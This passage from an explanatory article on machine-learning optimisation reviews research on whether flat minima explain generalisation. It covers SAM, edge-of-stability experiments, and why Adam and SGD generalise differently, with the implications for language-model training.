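Rescaling can raise sharpness without limit, but in the one-input networks it can't lower sharpness below 1 + 2∫|f″|g. Low sharpness therefore shows that such a function is smooth, but high sharpness doesn't show that it is rough. If Adam ends at a sharper solution than SGD, its function may still be just as smooth.

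### Experiments up to 2023

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured the sharpness of a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches led to sharper solutions, as Keskar and colleagues had found. But the regularised networks generalised better than the unregularised ones, even though they tended to be sharper.

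Kaur and colleagues tested the link between sharpness and generalisation by changing sharpness in several ways. They trained a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, larger steps lowered the sharpness and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, larger steps still lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to 2/η, where η is the step size, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. Some small-batch runs had much better test accuracy than large-batch runs that ended at similar sharpness.

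They then increased the step size and the batch size together. With a batch size 20,000 times the step size, they used step sizes from 0.005 to 0.025 and batches of 100 to 500 images. The larger steps gave lower sharpness throughout training, but test accuracy stayed about the same.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) provides a more direct test. It aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, which at a minimum is approximately

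L + ½ρ²S

With ρ = 0.05 and a sharpness of 200, the penalty is 0.25. A larger ρ lowered sharpness at both small and large batch sizes, but improved accuracy only at small ones. At large batch sizes, accuracy sometimes fell. Kaur and colleagues also report that very strong dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowers both sharpness and accuracy. Batch normalisation can improve accuracy without consistently lowering sharpness.

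Large steps and SAM help in ordinary small-batch training. But these results show that lower sharpness alone is not enough to produce that benefit, since the same reduction in sharpness didn't help in large-batch training.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and co-authors tried to meet the rescaling objection by using adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move by an amount proportional to its own size, so that rescaling the layers does not change the result. They measured it in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and in versions of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped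 generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three cases in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks do not generalise, and neither do the networks that sharpness-minimising algorithms find. In the third, some of the flattest networks again fail to generalise, but the algorithms still find ones that do.

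Their main example has inputs of +1s and −1s, with the product of the first two as the label. Without bias terms, the flattest networks generalise. With bias terms, a neuron can respond to a single example, so a flat network can memorise the data. Because these inputs all have the same length, this is possible for any labels. Adding a normalisation layer produces the third case, in which the algorithms generalise but some equally flat networks do not, so low sharpness alone can't explain why the algorithms generalise.

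### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights at many step sizes η, mainly on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Every step size below 2/S_max, where S_max is the highest sharpness on the gradient flow path, gave nearly the same final sharpness and sum of absolute weights. Above 2/S_max, the final sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η, but the sum of absolute weights grew roughly linearly with η.

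Small weights are also associated with good generalisation, but a larger step gives flatter solutions with larger weights. In every setting, some step size above 2/S_max gave a lower test error than the smaller ones. On MNIST with squared error, the test error rose again at the largest steps. This rise was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent there with squared error.

The paper explains the conflict with a linear model that has a single training example. The prediction is w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4 and the target is 4:

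| Solution | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| w = (2, 0), which uses only x₁ | 4 | 16 |
| w = (0, 1), which uses only x₂ | 1 | 64 |

The flattest solution uses the weakest input, so it needs the largest weights. Large steps favour this solution, while very small steps from a small starting point favour the one with the smallest weights. The paper proves that neither solution minimises the expected error on new data. In this regression problem, the solution with the smallest weights does better than the flattest one, but in a similarly simple classification problem the flattest one does better.

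Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, ask which training examples benefit from the limit on sharpness. They trained a fully connected network to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and followed four groups of 50 examples: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images altered to lie far from their class, and images with the wrong label. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split each run in two. One copy kept the same step size, and the other halved it, which doubled the limit.

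At equal training time (the number of steps multiplied by η), the copy held at lower sharpness had learned the unusual and mislabelled images faster, and the typical and boundary images more slowly. This happened because the unusual images' gradients pointed along the sharpest direction. When Kwag and colleagues moved the same images equally far in random directions, the effect mostly disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, the copy learned only the mislabelled images faster, because the gradients of the correctly labelled images shrank as the network became confident. A limit on sharpness can therefore make a network fit wrong labels faster, although in the one-input theory it prevents the network from fitting all of them.

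For cats and dogs, the boundary images dominated the sharpest direction instead, and staying at the edge of stability made the network more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes to boundary images. When Kwag and colleagues moved the altered images farther away, the altered images dominated and the result reversed. They suggest that such differences explain why studies of flatness disagree. The robustness results come from a single random seed, so they give this idea only preliminary support. The correlations that Čović and colleagues reported in 2026 held at a fixed learning rate but not at a decaying one, which also suggests that the link between flatness and generalisation depends on the training setup.

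### Does curvature explain Adam's record against SGD?

Wilson and co-authors argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) that adaptive methods generalise worse than SGD. In their experiments on image classification, language modelling and parsing, adaptive methods often made faster progress early in training, but SGD and momentum did as well or better on new data.

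They also constructed a problem in which adaptive methods fail. A linear model has to predict labels of +1 and −1, most of them positive, by minimising squared error. Every example has one feature equal to its label and two features that always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, and each negative example has five such features.

Starting from zero, Adam without the constant ε moves every weight by the same amount, because dividing by √ν removes the size of the gradient. It ends with a weight of ¼ on the label feature, ¼ on each constant feature, and ¼ or −¼ on each example's own features. This fits the training data exactly. On a new example the network has not seen the example's own features, so it adds ±¼ from the label feature to ½ from the constant ones. With six positive and four negative training examples, the outputs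 are:

| New example | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Label −1 | −0.58 | 0.25 |

On one linear classification problem with a quadratic loss, Adam predicts a positive label for every unseen example, while gradient descent classifies them all correctly. The Hessian is the same at every point because the model is linear and the loss is quadratic. The two solutions therefore have the same sharpness, and curvature can't explain why only one of them generalises. The cause is that Adam gives rare and common features equal weight.

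Choi and co-authors replied in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that much of the reported gap came from limited tuning. With a large enough ε, Adam becomes momentum with a step size of η/ε, so it should never do worse than momentum once all its settings are tuned. In their experiments on image and language tasks, Adam never did worse, and the gap Wilson and co-authors found on CIFAR-10 disappeared.

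This doesn't settle whether curvature matters. With a very large ε, Adam has the same limit on raw sharpness as gradient descent, so tuning could close the gap by restoring that limit. Tuning could also close the gap by improving the step-size schedule or the weight decay, even if sharpness doesn't matter. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the sharpness of the tuned solutions.

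The strongest evidence for a curvature explanation comes from the 2022 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, where the Adam settings that led to sharper solutions also led to higher test error. That comparison covered only Adam. According to Kaur and colleagues, Zhang and co-authors found that the correlation between sharpness and generalisation breaks down when the optimiser changes from SGD to Adam. Sharpness may therefore help to predict which runs of the same optimiser generalise better, but it doesn't reliably predict whether Adam or SGD will.

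In other problems, Adam generalises better. It needs fewer examples in sparse regression. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva and co-authors trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate two classes of points drawn from Gaussian distributions. Gradient descent learned a nearly straight boundary, although a bent one was better. Adam learned more varied features and a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. Its test accuracy was higher, both on data like the training data and under some distribution shifts.

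They found the same advantage on datasets with a misleading shortcut, such as a background that usually matches the label. SGD tends to rely on the simple shortcut and fails when the shortcut stops working, while Adam is more likely to learn the other features as well. Their proof compares the gradients that the two methods follow and does not use curvature. Adam gives faint or rare features as much weight as strong ones, which hurts it in Wilson and co-authors' example but helps it here. Which optimiser generalises better therefore depends on whether the extra features are useful.

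### Why language models use adaptive methods

Adam's main advantage on language models is faster training. Kunstner and co-authors traced part of this to word frequencies in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024). If one word makes up 5% of a text and another 0.001%, the first contributes about 5,000 times as many examples to the average gradient. Gradient descent therefore lowers the loss quickly on common words and very slowly on rare ones. Since rare words together make up a large part of the text, the total loss falls slowly. Adam's rescaling lets it make progress on both common and rare words. The same gap appeared in a simple linear model with unbalanced classes, so the gap does not require a transformer or mini-batch noise.

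Overfitting is also less of a concern in pretraining, because the training set is so large that the model sees most passages only once or a few times. If every batch is new, the loss on it before the update is an unbiased measure of performance on unseen text from the same source, and there is no generalisation gap for flatter solutions to reduce. The optimiser that lowers the training loss faster then also does better on new text. In the 2025 comparison on language models, SAM reached lower sharpness than AdamW but higher validation loss.

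When a model is fine-tuned on a small dataset, it sees the same examples several times and can memorise them, so a preference for smoother functions could still matter.
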